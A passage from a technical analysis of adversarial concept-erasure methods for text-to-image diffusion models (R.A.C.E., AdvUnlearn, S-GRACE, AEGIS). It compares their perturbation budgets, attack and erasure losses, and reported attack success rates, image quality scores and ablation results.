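Most of this allowance falls on padding. *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks* (2023) points out that the U-Net attends to all 77 vectors, including the padding. If the concept's name is a single token, the start marker, the name and the end marker fill three positions and padding fills the other 74. R.A.C.E. perturbs the padding positions as freely as the others, so padding can account for 96% of the perturbation's squared length.

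An ℓ∞ limit also lets the attack move farther in some directions than in others. The attack can move 0.1 along a direction that involves only one number and 24.3 along a direction that spreads evenly over all 59,136. An ℓ2 limit would allow the same distance in every direction. Nothing suggests that the directions favoured by the ℓ∞ limit are the ones that carry the concept.

### Whether the radius or the steps set the limit

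In R.A.C.E., the radius limits the size of the perturbation, because ten steps are already more than enough to cross the allowed range. Extra steps can help the attack find a better point within that range, but they don't extend it.

AdvUnlearn has no stated radius, so its step count limits the perturbation instead. If every step follows the sign of the gradient, 30 steps of 0.001 move each number in the perturbation by at most 0.03. That figure is an estimate, because Zhang and colleagues write out the sign step only for a faster one-step variant and describe the 30-step attack simply as gradient descent. A plain gradient step moves a number by the step size times the gradient, so 30 steps would move it by 0.015 with a constant gradient of 0.5 and by 1.5 with a gradient of 50. S-GRACE's published algorithm uses plain gradient steps, so its step size and step count don't bound the perturbation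 unless the gradients are known. AEGIS uses sign steps, but Li and colleagues give no radius for it either.

This difference affects how to interpret experiments that vary the number of steps. Doubling the steps in R.A.C.E. makes the attack search the same set of perturbations more thoroughly. Doubling them in AdvUnlearn also enlarges the set, so a change in robustness could come from a better search or a wider threat model. To separate the two effects, a designer can add a fixed radius, project the perturbation back within it after each step, and vary the step count.

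The two methods also differ in that R.A.C.E. measures distance from the concept's own text embedding, while AdvUnlearn measures it from its attack's random starting vector, which sits in front of the prompt. AdvUnlearn's 0.03 therefore does not measure how close the result is to the concept.

### The same number before and after the text encoder

The limits of 0.1 and 0.03 can't be compared directly because they apply to vectors of very different lengths. *A Neural Space-Time Representation for Text-to-Image Personalization* (2023) reports that real token embeddings in CLIP, before the encoder, range from about 0.25 to 0.45 in length. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) give a typical value of about 0.4 in *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*. Changing all 768 numbers of a token embedding by 0.03 produces a perturbation of length 0.03 × √768 ≈ 0.83, about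 twice the length of an ordinary token's vector. With sign steps, the attack could cover a distance of 0.4 after 15 of its 30 steps, which is enough to cancel a typical vector.

The encoder's output vectors are probably much longer. CLIP's text encoder ends with a layer normalisation, which gives the numbers in each vector a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then applies learned scales and shifts. If the scales are near 1 and the shifts near 0, each vector has a length of roughly √768 ≈ 27.7. R.A.C.E.'s largest change to one position, 2.8, would then be about a tenth of that. On this rough estimate, the larger number, 0.1, describes the much smaller perturbation relative to vector length.

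Perturbation budgets are easier to compare across methods when expressed relative to the size of the vectors they apply to. The 10% limit at the top of the range used for language models would let a CLIP token embedding move a distance of only 0.04, or about 0.0014 per coordinate. An attack taking AdvUnlearn's sign steps would reach that limit in less than two steps. AdvUnlearn's attack may therefore move an embedding about 20 times as far as that limit allows.

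Euclidean distance in token-embedding space is also a poor guide to meaning. Kim, Park and colleagues found that the tokens nearest to "apple" by this measure included an invisible formatting character, "altrin" and "samanthaprabhu". By cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, the nearest were "apples", "fruit", "peach", "pear" and "egg". Meaning seems to depend mostly on a vector's direction, so a ball around a token may include unrelated tokens before it includes synonyms. Limiting the angle between the original and perturbed vectors might work better.

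Lengthening a vector beyond the natural scale has less and less effect, because the encoder normalises its input before each layer. Kim, Park and colleagues show that the contribution of a token's position to the normalised signal shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the vector's length. They trained a small classifier to recover a token's position, and it was always right for ordinary tokens but almost never for embeddings learned by textual inversion, a technique that fits a new token embedding to example images and often produces vectors longer than 20. Zhang and colleagues used the same technique in their learned-embedding attack on AdvUnlearn. Their vectors may well lie far outside the training attack's range, which would help explain why this attack beat the text-based ones.

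### What R.A.C.E.'s sweep measures

Kim and colleagues chose ε = 0.1 for R.A.C.E. after trying three radii and two step counts. Each cell below lists the attack success rates (ASR) for radii of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2.

| Concept | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 88%, 88%, 88% | 90%, 92%, 94% |
| Nudity | 94%, 96%, 99% | 94%, 99%, 97% |
| Violence | 96%, 98%, 100% | 95%, 99%, 99% |
| Illegal acts | 92%, 97%, 100% | 95%, 97%, 97% |
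| Church | 70%, 86%, 90% | 74%, 82%, 96% |
| Golf ball | 74%, 82%, 96% | 32%, 56%, 74% |
| Parachute | 60%, 68%, 88% | 56%, 76%, 90% |

These rates can't be the defended models' results in the paper's main test. In that test, UnlearnDiffAtk had an ASR of 47% against the R.A.C.E. model for nudity and 4% against the one for Van Gogh, compared with 96% and 88% here at the same radius and ten steps. Kim and colleagues also write that ε = 0.2 "marginally outperforms" 0.1, although its rates are higher, which makes sense only if they are judging the attack rather than the defence. The sweep most likely shows how often the inner attack recovers a concept that ESD has erased from the model.

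Row names like "RACE-Nudity" could also mean, though this is less likely, that the attack was run on models already trained with R.A.C.E. In that case, the defended models would still fail against their own training attack almost every time. Either way, the sweep does not show how robust a model becomes when trained at each radius.

The golf ball row also needs care. Its three values for 10 steps are identical to the church values for 20 steps, and its rates fall sharply when the steps double. A copying error is a plausible explanation.

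The sweep supports the choice of ten steps. At ε = 0.1, going from 10 to 20 steps changed the ASR by at most 4 points for Van Gogh, nudity, violence, illegal acts and church, and by 8 points for parachute. One would expect this when the radius limits the attack.

The case for ε = 0.1 is weaker because the sweep measures only whether the attack can find the concept. The radius also determines how large a region the outer update must remove the concept from. For nudity, the attack succeeded 94% of the time even at 0.05, so it hardly needs a larger radius to find the concept at the start of training. A radius of 0.05 might still be too small to protect the model against prompts, and the attack might need a larger one later, once the model is harder to break. Kim and colleagues reject 0.2 because a stronger attack may damage image quality, but they report no FID for models trained at that radius.

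The experiments in Zhang and colleagues' paper and in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* vary the placement of the attack, the number of steps, the retain prompts and the loss weights, but neither paper compares models trained at different radii. The second paper reports that R.A.C.E. takes 72 minutes to train per concept, so training models for all seven concepts at three radii would take only about 25 hours.

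### What the radius bought for different concepts

With the radius fixed at 0.1, R.A.C.E. had very different effects on the seven concepts. The table shows the changes from ESD to R.A.C.E., with ASR measured under UnlearnDiffAtk.

| Erased concept | Fall in ASR (points) | Rise in FID | Change in CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 33 | 6.28 | −0.048 |
| Van Gogh | 32 | 1.49 | +0.003 |
| Church | 30 | 4.24 | −0.017 |
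| Parachute | 22 | 6.70 | −0.030 |
| Violence | 11 | 7.16 | −0.046 |
| Golf ball | 10 | 4.74 | −0.026 |
| Illegal acts | 5 | 3.37 | −0.026 |

Erasing violence reduced image quality more than erasing nudity did, but improved robustness only a third as much. Training the model to erase a region evidently reduces image quality whether or not the region contains the prompts that attackers use. If the concept's name is a poor centre for the ball, as Kim and colleagues suspect for violence and illegal acts, enlarging the radius to compensate sacrifices a lot of image quality. The 10-point gain for golf ball is better than it looks, because ESD had already reduced its ASR to 16%.

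Erasing Van Gogh's style reduced image quality much less than erasing the other concepts did. Kim and colleagues offer two explanations. First, following ESD's recommendations, they tuned mainly the cross-attention layers for the style and other layers for the remaining concepts. Second, concepts may overlap in the model's internal representation, so pushing away the neighbourhood of one concept distorts others. If the first explanation is right, the loss of quality at a given ε depends partly on which weights the outer update is allowed to change.

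The measured quality loss depends on how FID is computed. Kim and colleagues computed it on 5,000 images. In *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, which uses 30,000 captions, moving from ESD to R.A.C.E. raised FID by only 1.69 for nudity, from 14.36 to 16.05, and by 3.79 for violence. The increase was still larger for violence than for nudity, but a designer comparing budgets should compute FID the same way for all of them.

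FID is also too coarse to show which concepts are damaged. Kim and colleagues therefore generated 5,000 images from prompts such as "an image of [class name]" and asked an image classifier to identify the object. When they erased "parachute", the classifier's accuracy on the other objects was 57% with ESD and 41% with R.A.C.E. The corresponding drop was from 45% to 35% for golf ball and from 57% to 53% for church. Accuracy on parachute itself fell only from 6% to 2%, so R.A.C.E. damaged other objects more than it improved ordinary erasure. It improves erasure mainly under attack. Kim and colleagues attribute the damage to the perturbation ball around the erased concept, which may also affect nearby concepts.

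### Widening the attacked set

A designer can also enlarge the attacked set without changing ε, by adding more centres or more attack embeddings. R.A.C.E.'s synonym variant adds centres by also erasing three words close to "nudity". Kim and colleagues also tried to limit the change to the model, using a penalty that keeps its weights close to the original ones. The table shows both variants for nudity.

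| Training | ASR, no attack | ASR, P4D | ASR, UnlearnDiffAtk | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% | 75% | 80% | 0.793 | 18.88 |
| R.A.C.E. | 5% | 49% | 47% | 0.745 | 25.16 |
| R.A.C.E. with weight penalty | 7% | 60% | 62% | 0.759 | 24.42 |
| R.A.C.E. with synonyms | 2% | 42% | 46% | 0.720 | 30.97 |

The synonyms' gain in robustness was one or two of the 142 test prompts under UnlearnDiffAtk and about ten under P4D, but they raised FID by almost as much as R.A.C.E. had when added to ESD. The weight penalty was also a poor trade, since it improved FID by 0.74 but lost 15 of the 33 points of robustness under UnlearnDiffAtk.

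S-GRACE provides the cleanest evidence on the number of attack embeddings, because its experiment varies only that number. Each round of S-GRACE creates a batch of attack embeddings and then trains the text encoder against them. Raising the batch size from 8 to 16 lowered the ASR for nudity under UnlearnDiffAtk from 12.68% to 11.97%. On 142 prompts, that is a drop from 18 successful attacks to 17, which could easily be chance. FID rose from 15.01 to 15.96, and the CLIP score fell from 29.44 to 29.21 (on a scale where 100 is a perfect match). The original model's FID in this test is 14.05, so the increase over the original roughly doubled, from 0.96 to 1.91.

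S-GRACE's erasure loss averages over the batch, so a larger batch doesn't simply push the weights harder. S-GRACE attributes the result to the additional embeddings, which cover more of the concept's region and therefore also distort more of what lies around it. R.A.C.E.'s synonyms cause the same problem on a larger scale.

Comparisons between methods support the same conclusion. The table gives each method's training time, its ASR for nudity under UnlearnDiffAtk, and its total number of attack embeddings over a training run, as counted in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. CPE and RECE are two other erasure methods that search for attack embeddings.

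| Method | Attack embeddings | Minutes | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| R.A.C.E. | 1,000 | 72 | 47.00% |
| AdvUnlearn | 800 | 1,170 | 21.13% |
| CPE | 608 | 54 | 30.28% |
| Receler | 500 | 90 | 42.25% |
| S-GRACE | 32 | 4 | 12.68% |
| RECE | 3 | under 1 | 65.49% |

The counts for R.A.C.E. and AdvUnlearn are lower than the 3,000 and 1,000 updates in the original papers, so the runs may not match exactly. The methods also train different weights with different losses. Still, S-GRACE was the most robust of the six with 32 embeddings, and R.A.C.E. was among the least robust with 1,000. Three embeddings were evidently too few for RECE, but beyond some small number, the choice of embeddings seems to matter more than their number.

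Widening the set does not always reduce quality. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) proposes Diversified Unlearning, which represents a concept by a distribution of inputs instead of the single keyword other methods use. The paper reports better erasure and preservation, and more resistance to three kinds of recovery attack, including Ring-A-Bell. That fits the view that R.A.C.E.'s synonyms added little because they were too close to the original word.

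Another option is to restrict the directions in which the attack can move. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026), in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, define the set of allowed inputs as

```
S_r(c) = { x + U·a :  ‖a‖₂ ≤ r }
```

Here x is the text embedding of a prompt that contains the concept c, the columns of U are a small number of directions related to the concept, and a sets how far to move along each. The radius r limits only the movement along these directions. Mansi and colleagues find a direction by training a simple classifier to separate prompts about the concept from neutral prompts. A training attack confined to such a set would use its whole budget on related directions and might therefore do less collateral damage, but they use the set only to test finished models. The chosen direction may also miss barely coherent prompts, which attacks that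 optimise tokens with gradients often produce. In the few cases where existing attacks beat their estimate of the worst-case leakage, the successful prompts were of this kind.

### The attacker's budget in the test

ASR also depends on the test attack's budget, which papers often set differently from the training budget. Zhang and colleagues train AdvUnlearn against one prefix token but test it against UnlearnDiffAtk with five tokens for nudity and three for styles and objects. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* uses five tokens for objects as well in the same attack, so the two papers' ASRs for "church" may come from attacks of different strength.

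The ASR also depends on the number of attempts. Mansi and colleagues attacked three erased versions of SD-Turbo, a faster relative of Stable Diffusion, with budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries and five random seeds per budget. With 100 queries, the ASR was 0% for all three models. With 10,000, it was 8% for ESD, 65% for UCE and 60% for TraSCE, which steers the generation process without retraining. Both the rates and the spread between seeds were still growing at the largest budget. An ASR is therefore informative only alongside the number of queries, steps and tokens that the attacker had.

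## Choosing what the attack optimises

The search space and budget determine which inputs the attack can try, and its loss determines which one it selects by scoring how well each input brings the concept back. R.A.C.E. and AdvUnlearn use different losses, and neither is simply the erasure loss with the sign reversed.

### A diffusion model as a classifier

R.A.C.E.'s loss comes from a second use of image generators. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023) showed that a trained text-to-image model can label pictures without further training. Given a picture x and N candidate prompts, Bayes' rule converts the probability that the model generates x from each prompt into the probability that each prompt describes x:

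```
p(cᵢ | x) = p(cᵢ) · p(x | cᵢ) / [ p(c₁) · p(x | c₁) + … + p(c_N) · p(x | c_N) ]
```

If every prompt is equally likely beforehand, the terms p(cᵢ) cancel. That leaves p(x | c), which nobody can compute exactly, because it sums over every path from pure noise to x. The derivation replaces its logarithm with a lower bound, the same one that diffusion training optimises. Apart from terms that are equal for all prompts, this bound is the negative of the denoising error:

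```
error(c)   =  average over n and t of  wₜ · ‖ n − Φ(zₜ, t, c) ‖²
p(cᵢ | x)  ≈  exp(−error(cᵢ)) / [ exp(−error(c₁)) + … + exp(−error(c_N)) ]
```

The program adds noise n to the picture's latent and asks the denoiser to recover it with each prompt in turn. The best label is the prompt with the smallest error. Suppose an erased model is given a photograph of a church, and its error is 10 with "house", 11 with "tree" and 13 with "church". The formula gives "house" 71%, "tree" 26% and "church" 3.5%. Adding 100 to all three errors would not change these percentages, because classification depends only on the differences between errors, as *Just Leaf It* (2024) points out.

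*A Score-Based Density Formula, with Applications in Diffusion Generative Models* (2024) gives theoretical support for using the bound in place of the likelihood. The bound prescribes the weights wₜ, but classifiers often use different ones. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023) reweights the timesteps, and *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) uses 50 timesteps spread over the whole range for most tasks but only timesteps 800 to 999 for attribute tasks.

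### From classifier to attack

An attacker wants an input that the erased model treats as a good description of a picture of the concept. In classifier terms, the attack takes such a picture x̃ and looks for the perturbation δ that maximises p(c + δ | x̃). The other prompts' errors do not depend on δ, so lowering the error of c + δ always raises its probability. The attack can therefore ignore the other prompts and minimise a single error:

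```
R.A.C.E.:  δ = the allowed perturbation that minimises ‖ n − Φ(z̃ₜ, t, c + δ) ‖²
```

Here z̃ₜ is the noisy latent of x̃. Kim and colleagues note that textual inversion minimises the same error over all timesteps, so it too can be seen as a targeted attack.

Dropping the other prompts does not change which δ is best, but it makes the loss harder to interpret. In the church example, an attack that lowers the error from 13 to 9 raises the probability of its input from 3.5% to 67%. One that lowers the error only to 11 raises the probability to 21%, and the model still gives "house" a higher probability, so a fall in the loss does not show that the attack succeeded. Comparing the attacked input's error with the error for an empty prompt would be more informative.

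The derivation also needs a picture of the concept, but R.A.C.E.'s algorithm uses a latent that it has partly denoised from random noise. When Kim and colleagues describe the attack on its own, the erased model does this denoising, so the latent may not contain the concept at all. The attack evidently still works, since the radius sweep most likely shows it recovering erased concepts in most cases. This is possibly because the latent is still mostly noise at large t, so it matters less which model produced it.

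### The true noise or the original model's prediction

AdvUnlearn's attack compares the edited model's prediction for an input c′ with the original model's prediction for the concept, Φ₀(zₜ, t, cₑ), instead of with the true noise. The two losses are closer than they look. Many combinations of picture and noise produce the same noisy latent, and training with a squared error pushes a denoiser to predict the average noise over all of them. Suppose that the latents come from real pictures of the concept and that the original model predicts this average perfectly. Then

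```
average of ‖ n − Φ(zₜ, t, c′) ‖²  =  average of ‖ Φ₀(zₜ, t, cₑ) − Φ(zₜ, t, c′) ‖²  +  constant
```

The constant is the spread of the true noise around its average and does not depend on c′, so under these assumptions both losses have the same best input.

The loss against the true noise has noisier gradients than the matching loss, which compares the attacked model's prediction with the original model's. Suppose the true noise for one number in the latent is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, and the original model predicts 0.5. If the attacked model predicts 0.6, the average loss against the true noise is (0.09 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.05, which is the matching loss of 0.01 plus a constant of 0.04. But if the noise in a single draw is 0.7, a gradient step on the loss against the true noise moves the prediction up, away from 0.5, while a step on the matching loss always moves it toward 0.5.

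| | R.A.C.E. | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|
| What the attack tries to match | The sampled noise n | The original model's prediction for the concept |
| Pictures of the concept | Needed in the derivation, replaced by a generated latent in the algorithm | None |
| Extra passes through the original model | None | One per latent |
| Cost of each attack step | Forward and backward through the U-Net | The same, plus the text encoder |

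AdvUnlearn's extra pass through the original model adds little computation. If the latent stays the same during the 30 attack steps, the program can compute the original model's prediction once and reuse it. The outer update also uses that prediction to build the ESD target.

The true-noise loss could have an advantage when it is computed on real pictures. Real pictures of violence could include scenes that the word "violence" describes poorly, while the original model's prediction for "violence" reflects only what the model associates with that word. R.A.C.E. was weak on this concept, but it does not get this benefit because its algorithm generates its latents from the word.

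Test attacks use the same two kinds of loss. According to Zhang and colleagues, P4D takes its guidance from a frozen copy of the original model, while UnlearnDiffAtk uses the classifier view and needs no second model. In the nudity results given earlier, the two attacks were about equally successful against R.A.C.E., and likewise against AdvUnlearn. This suggests that training against one loss also protects against the other. The results for objects fit this less well, because after R.A.C.E. training UnlearnDiffAtk recovered churches more often than P4D did, even though its loss is closer to the training attack's.

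### Why the two sides have different losses

In the standard min-max problem, the attacker maximises exactly the loss that the defender minimises. Such a game is zero-sum, because any gain for one side is an equal loss for the other. To see how far AdvUnlearn departs from this, write b for the shift of the edited model's prediction from neutral, Φ(zₜ, t, c′) − Φ₀(zₜ, t, ∅), and d for the shift that the concept causes in the original model, Φ₀(zₜ, t, cₑ) − Φ₀(zₜ, t, ∅). Assume also that the ESD target keeps the ordinary concept prompt. Then

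```
erasure loss  =  ‖ b + η·d ‖²
attack loss   =  ‖ b − d ‖²

with η = 1:   − attack loss  =  erasure loss − 2·‖b‖² − 2·‖d‖²
```

The attacker cannot change d, so minimising the attack loss is equivalent to maximising the erasure loss minus a penalty on moving far from neutral. The penalty stops the attack from favouring extreme predictions. In the earlier example with one number, the erasure loss is 26.01 at a prediction of 5 and 0.36 at the concept's own prediction of 0.5, so a zero-sum attacker would choose 5. AdvUnlearn's attack loss is 20.25 at 5 and 0 at 0.5, so its attacker would choose 0.5. R.A.C.E.'s loss works the same way, with the sampled noise in place of the concept's prediction.

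Giving up the zero-sum form has two costs. First, a small erasure loss at the attack's chosen input no longer implies a small erasure loss at every allowed input, because some other input may have a larger one. Second, the gradient becomes less exact. The attack's best input c* shifts whenever the weights θ change, so the full gradient of the defender's loss has two parts:

```
full gradient = (effect of θ with c* fixed) + (effect of θ through the change in c*)
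```

In a zero-sum game, Danskin's theorem lets the defender ignore the part of the gradient that comes from the attack's solution c* changing with the model's weights, provided that c* is a unique maximum. When the attacker and defender use different losses, that part is generally not zero. AdvUnlearn ignores it anyway by treating c* as a constant in each outer update.

Zhang and colleagues chose a two-level formulation to loosen the zero-sum constraint. The lower level is a rule that selects c* for the current weights, and the upper level can minimise any loss at that input. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* describes adversarial erasure methods in general the same way, as alternating between an attack loss and an erasure loss, both specific to the method. S-GRACE, for example, adds a semantic term to its attack loss.

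The two-level form still provides a useful guarantee, at least in principle. Suppose the attack finds the true minimum c* and the outer update brings ‖b + η·d‖ at that input down to s. The triangle inequality then gives

```
‖ b − d ‖  ≥  (1 + η)·‖d‖ − s
```

Since c* is the allowed input that comes closest to the concept's original prediction, every other allowed input is at least this far away. With d = 0.3, η = 1 and s = 0.1, the distance is at least 0.5. The guarantee limits how close the attacker can get to the original prediction, which matters more to the defender than the worst-case erasure loss. It holds for only one latent and timestep, and it assumes the attack finds the exact minimum, which real attacks do not.

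Li and colleagues prove a similar bound for the ordinary concept prompt, without an attack. Their argument for the final timestep has a gap because it assumes that a small average loss over all timesteps implies a small loss at that one.

Research on image classifiers provides another argument for giving the attacker and defender separate losses. The defender wants few misclassifications, but the error count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so both sides normally use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) points out that cross-entropy is an upper bound on the classification error. Minimising it therefore helps the defender, but an attacker who maximises it may not cause more errors.

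An attacker who maximises cross-entropy can pick a perturbation that fails over one that succeeds. Suppose one perturbation gives the correct label a probability of 0.45 and the two wrong labels 0.275 each. The cross-entropy loss is 0.80, and the classifier is still right. Another perturbation gives the correct label 0.48 and one wrong label 0.50. The loss is lower, 0.73, but the classifier is now wrong.

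The paper therefore has the attacker maximise a lower bound on the error while the defender minimises an upper bound. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, reports competitive robustness for the resulting algorithm on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images. The proof does not carry over directly to image generators. Neither AdvUnlearn's attack loss nor R.A.C.E.'s has a proven relationship to how often a detector finds nudity in the generated images. The argument does show that a non-zero-sum game need not be worse than a min-max problem.

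### Where the perturbation enters the erasure loss

R.A.C.E. adds δ to the concept's embedding in the edited model's prediction but not in the target:

```
R.A.C.E. loss = ‖ Φ(zₜ, t, c + δ) − ( Φ₀(zₜ, t, ∅) − η · [ Φ₀(zₜ, t, c) − Φ₀(zₜ, t, ∅) ] ) ‖²
```

The alternative is to replace c with c + δ in both places. Kim and colleagues compared the two for nudity:

| Position of δ | ASR on unmodified prompts | FID | CLIP score |
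|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and target | 0.08 | 33.12 | 0.726 |
| Prediction only | 0.05 | 25.16 | 0.745 |

The difference in image quality is large. Perturbing only the prediction cut the increase in FID over plain ESD, which scored 18.88 in the same paper, from 14.24 to 6.28. The difference in ASR is much less certain, because it amounts to about four prompts if the test used the paper's usual 142 nudity prompts. The test also involved no attack, so it does not show which version is more robust.

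In the numerical example, suppose δ enters the target and the original model predicts 0.1 for c + δ, slightly below the neutral 0.2. With η = 1, the target becomes 0.2 − (0.1 − 0.2) = 0.3, which is on the same side of neutral as the concept's prediction of 0.5, so the outer update would push the model toward the concept. If the target uses the clean concept instead, it stays at −0.1 for every δ in the ball around the concept's embedding.

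AdvUnlearn's published description is ambiguous on this point. Zhang and colleagues write the outer loss as the ESD loss evaluated at c*, which literally means using c* for both the edited model's prediction and the target. Li and colleagues' comparison table instead lists the same fixed target that ESD uses. Using c* for both would probably do less damage in AdvUnlearn than in R.A.C.E., because AdvUnlearn's attacked prompt still contains the concept's name, so the original model would usually still draw the concept. It is worth checking this detail in the code before reimplementing the method.

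### Choosing a different target

The target is also a design choice. ESD pushes the concept's prediction past neutral, while other methods map the concept to a chosen substitute, such as "a photo". *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Bui, 2025) compares several kinds of substitute. Synonyms preserve other concepts best but barely erase anything, while unrelated concepts erase well but damage the rest of the model. The best substitutes are in the same category as the erased concept but aren't synonyms of it.

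Bui et al. (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, use this finding in Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), which selects a substitute cₜ automatically for each concept:

```
minimise over θ:  maximum over cₜ of [ ‖ Φ(cₑ) − Φ₀(cₜ) ‖²  +  λ · ‖ Φ(cₜ) − Φ₀(cₜ) ‖² ]
```

(The latent and timestep are omitted for readability.) Here the inner problem is a true maximisation. The second term is largest for the concept that erasure has damaged most, and the first keeps the search away from the erased concept. When Bui's team erased five objects, a classifier recognised the five objects that were not erased in 73.6% of images with AGE and 41.2% with ESD. AGE also erased the targets slightly better.

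AGE's targets limit side effects but do not make a model robust. In Li and colleagues' tests, UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity on 90.14% of prompts for AGE, compared with 73.24% for ESD.

### AEGIS and the centre of a concept

Li et al. designed AEGIS (ICLR 2026) to choose an attack target that improves robustness. They also start from the view that a diffusion model is a classifier, which implies that its noise predictions for words with similar meanings should form a cluster, like examples of one class. In the original model, the predictions for "nudity" and "naked" were close together, while those for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" were farther away. After ESD had erased "nudity", only the predictions for "nudity" and "naked" had changed much.

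Li and colleagues infer that "nudity" lies away from the centre of its own cluster. Erasing it leaves much of the cluster intact, and adversarial prompts, which they believe lie near the centre, can still reach the concept. They therefore build the target from a learned input c′, the adversarial erasure target, which replaces the concept in the ESD formula. The published objective is

```
minimise over θ:  [ maximum over c̃ of ‖ Φ(c*) − Φ₀(c̃) ‖² ]  +  λ · ½ ‖θ − θ₀‖²

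where  Φ₀(c̃)  stands for  Φ₀(∅) − η · [ Φ₀(c′) − Φ₀(∅) ]
```

Here c* is an attacked prompt found with AdvUnlearn's loss, and θ₀ is the original model's weights. The last term penalises changes to the weights, which replaces the use of retain prompts.

The paper is inconsistent about how close c′ is to the centre of the concept's cluster. Its abstract describes c′ as approximating that centre, but an appendix describes c′ as deliberately distant from it in both the original and the edited model. The two descriptions could be reconciled if the appendix were describing the final target, which lies on the other side of neutral, but it refers to c′ itself.

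### Whether AEGIS solves its min-max problem

The objective calls for a maximum over the target, but the algorithm never takes a step that increases this loss. It updates c′ with gradient descent on a different one:

```
c′ ← c′ − β · sign( gradient of [ ‖ Φ₀(c′) − Φ(cₑ) ‖² + ‖ Φ₀(c′) − Φ₀(cₑ) ‖² ] )
```

In the ablation experiments AEGIS takes one such step per outer update. The two squared distances add up to a simple expression. If m is the midpoint between the edited and the original model's predictions for the concept, then

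```
‖ Φ₀(c′) − Φ(cₑ) ‖² + ‖ Φ₀(c′) − Φ₀(cₑ) ‖²  =  2 · ‖ Φ₀(c′) − m ‖²  +  ½ · ‖ Φ(cₑ) − Φ₀(cₑ) ‖²
```

The last term does not depend on c′, so the update moves the original model's prediction for c′ toward m. This calculation uses only the word "nudity" and none of the other words in the cluster, so the loss does not directly compute the cluster's centre.

If c′ can reach any prediction it needs, training in the example settles when the edited model predicts 0.1. At the start, both models predict 0.5 for the concept, so m is 0.5 and the target is ESD's usual −0.1. As training lowers the edited model's prediction, the midpoint m falls and the target rises. When the edited model predicts 0.1, the midpoint is 0.3 and the target is 0.2 − (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.1, the same as the prediction. The erasure loss is then zero, its minimum. An attack that maximised this loss would immediately move the target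 away from the prediction.

In this simplified case, the new target is also weaker than ESD's, ending at 0.1 instead of −0.1, so the calculation does not explain why the method improves robustness. The real c′ is a learned token placed before the concept's prompt. It may not reach the midpoint, and its changing value may add helpful variation to the training. Li and colleagues do report that, after training with the new target, the edited model's predictions for all five words were farther from its predictions for their adversarial versions.

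A literal maximisation might not have worked. When Bui used PGD to search continuous embeddings for the concept that erasure damages most, the search quickly drifted to something resembling background noise, and Bui then restricted it to a list of real concepts. AEGIS avoids this problem because its descent keeps c′ tied to the concept's predictions. However, AEGIS is better described as three linked minimisations, over c*, c′ and θ, than as a min-max game.

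### What the new target achieved

Li and colleagues first added the new target to two existing methods, training the U-Net to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Method | ASR, no attack | ASR under UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 20.42% | 76.05% |
| ESD with the new target | 6.38% | 26.06% |
| AdvUnlearn | 15.45% | 64.79% |
| AdvUnlearn with the new target | 1.41% | 5.63% |

The new target lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 50 points for ESD and 59 points for AdvUnlearn. It made ESD, which has no attack on the prompt, far more robust than AdvUnlearn with its usual target. The inner attack still helped, since AdvUnlearn's ASR was 20 points lower than ESD's when both used the new target.

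The ablations of the full method support the same conclusion. AEGIS also corrects for conflicts between erasure and retention. When an erasure step would move the weights farther from their original values, AEGIS removes part of that movement, and the share removed can grow from 0 to 1 during training.

| Version of AEGIS | ASR under UnlearnDiffAtk | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8.45% | 17.43 |
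| Without the new target | 52.11% | 17.54 |
| With retain prompts replacing the weight penalty | 9.93% | 18.15 |
| Without the conflict correction | 26.24% | 19.84 |
| Correction at full strength from the start | 14.08% | 17.31 |

Removing the new target raised the number of successful attacks from about 12 to 74 of the 142 prompts and barely changed FID. The conflict correction also matters for both robustness and image quality. Replacing the weight penalty with retain prompts had little effect on robustness.

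The paper gives the ESD baseline as 76.05% in one table and 73.24% in another, a difference of four prompts. Its ablation table also pairs AdvUnlearn's ASR for the U-Net with the FID that Zhang and colleagues reported for the text encoder. Both errors are small compared with the effect of changing the target. More importantly, Li and colleagues report no run in which a random token or a fixed synonym replaces the learned one. Without that control, the experiments show that changing the target helps a lot, but not that the particular loss for c′ is the reason.

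AEGIS's advantage over AdvUnlearn also depends on which version of AdvUnlearn is used. Li and colleagues compare AEGIS with AdvUnlearn on the U-Net, where UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 38% of Van Gogh prompts and 58% of church prompts, compared with 12% and 6% for AEGIS. For AdvUnlearn's main version, on the text encoder, the attack success rates were 2% and 6% in Zhang and colleagues' tests. AEGIS also lost much of its robustness on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a different text encoder. The attack success rate against it for nudity was 26.76%, still well below the 73.94% for ESD and 58.45% for AdvUnlearn.

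## Estimating the attack's objective from few timesteps and noise samples

The attack losses of R.A.C.E. and AdvUnlearn are averages over all timesteps and all possible noise draws. The inner attack can't compute these averages exactly, so it estimates them from a sample. A small sample reduces the attack's compute, but the input it finds may not bring the concept back, and the outer update then trains the model to resist a harmless input.

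### Why the loss is an average

The text guides the denoiser at every timestep. At high timesteps it settles the layout, and at low timesteps it adds detail. An input that points toward a church at timestep 900 but not at 400 may not produce a church. A successful input must also work from many different starting noises. The attack therefore tries to lower the average error over all of them, which it estimates from N samples:

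```
estimated loss  =  (1/N) · sum over N samples (tᵢ, nᵢ) of ‖ nᵢ − Φ(z, tᵢ, c′) ‖²
```

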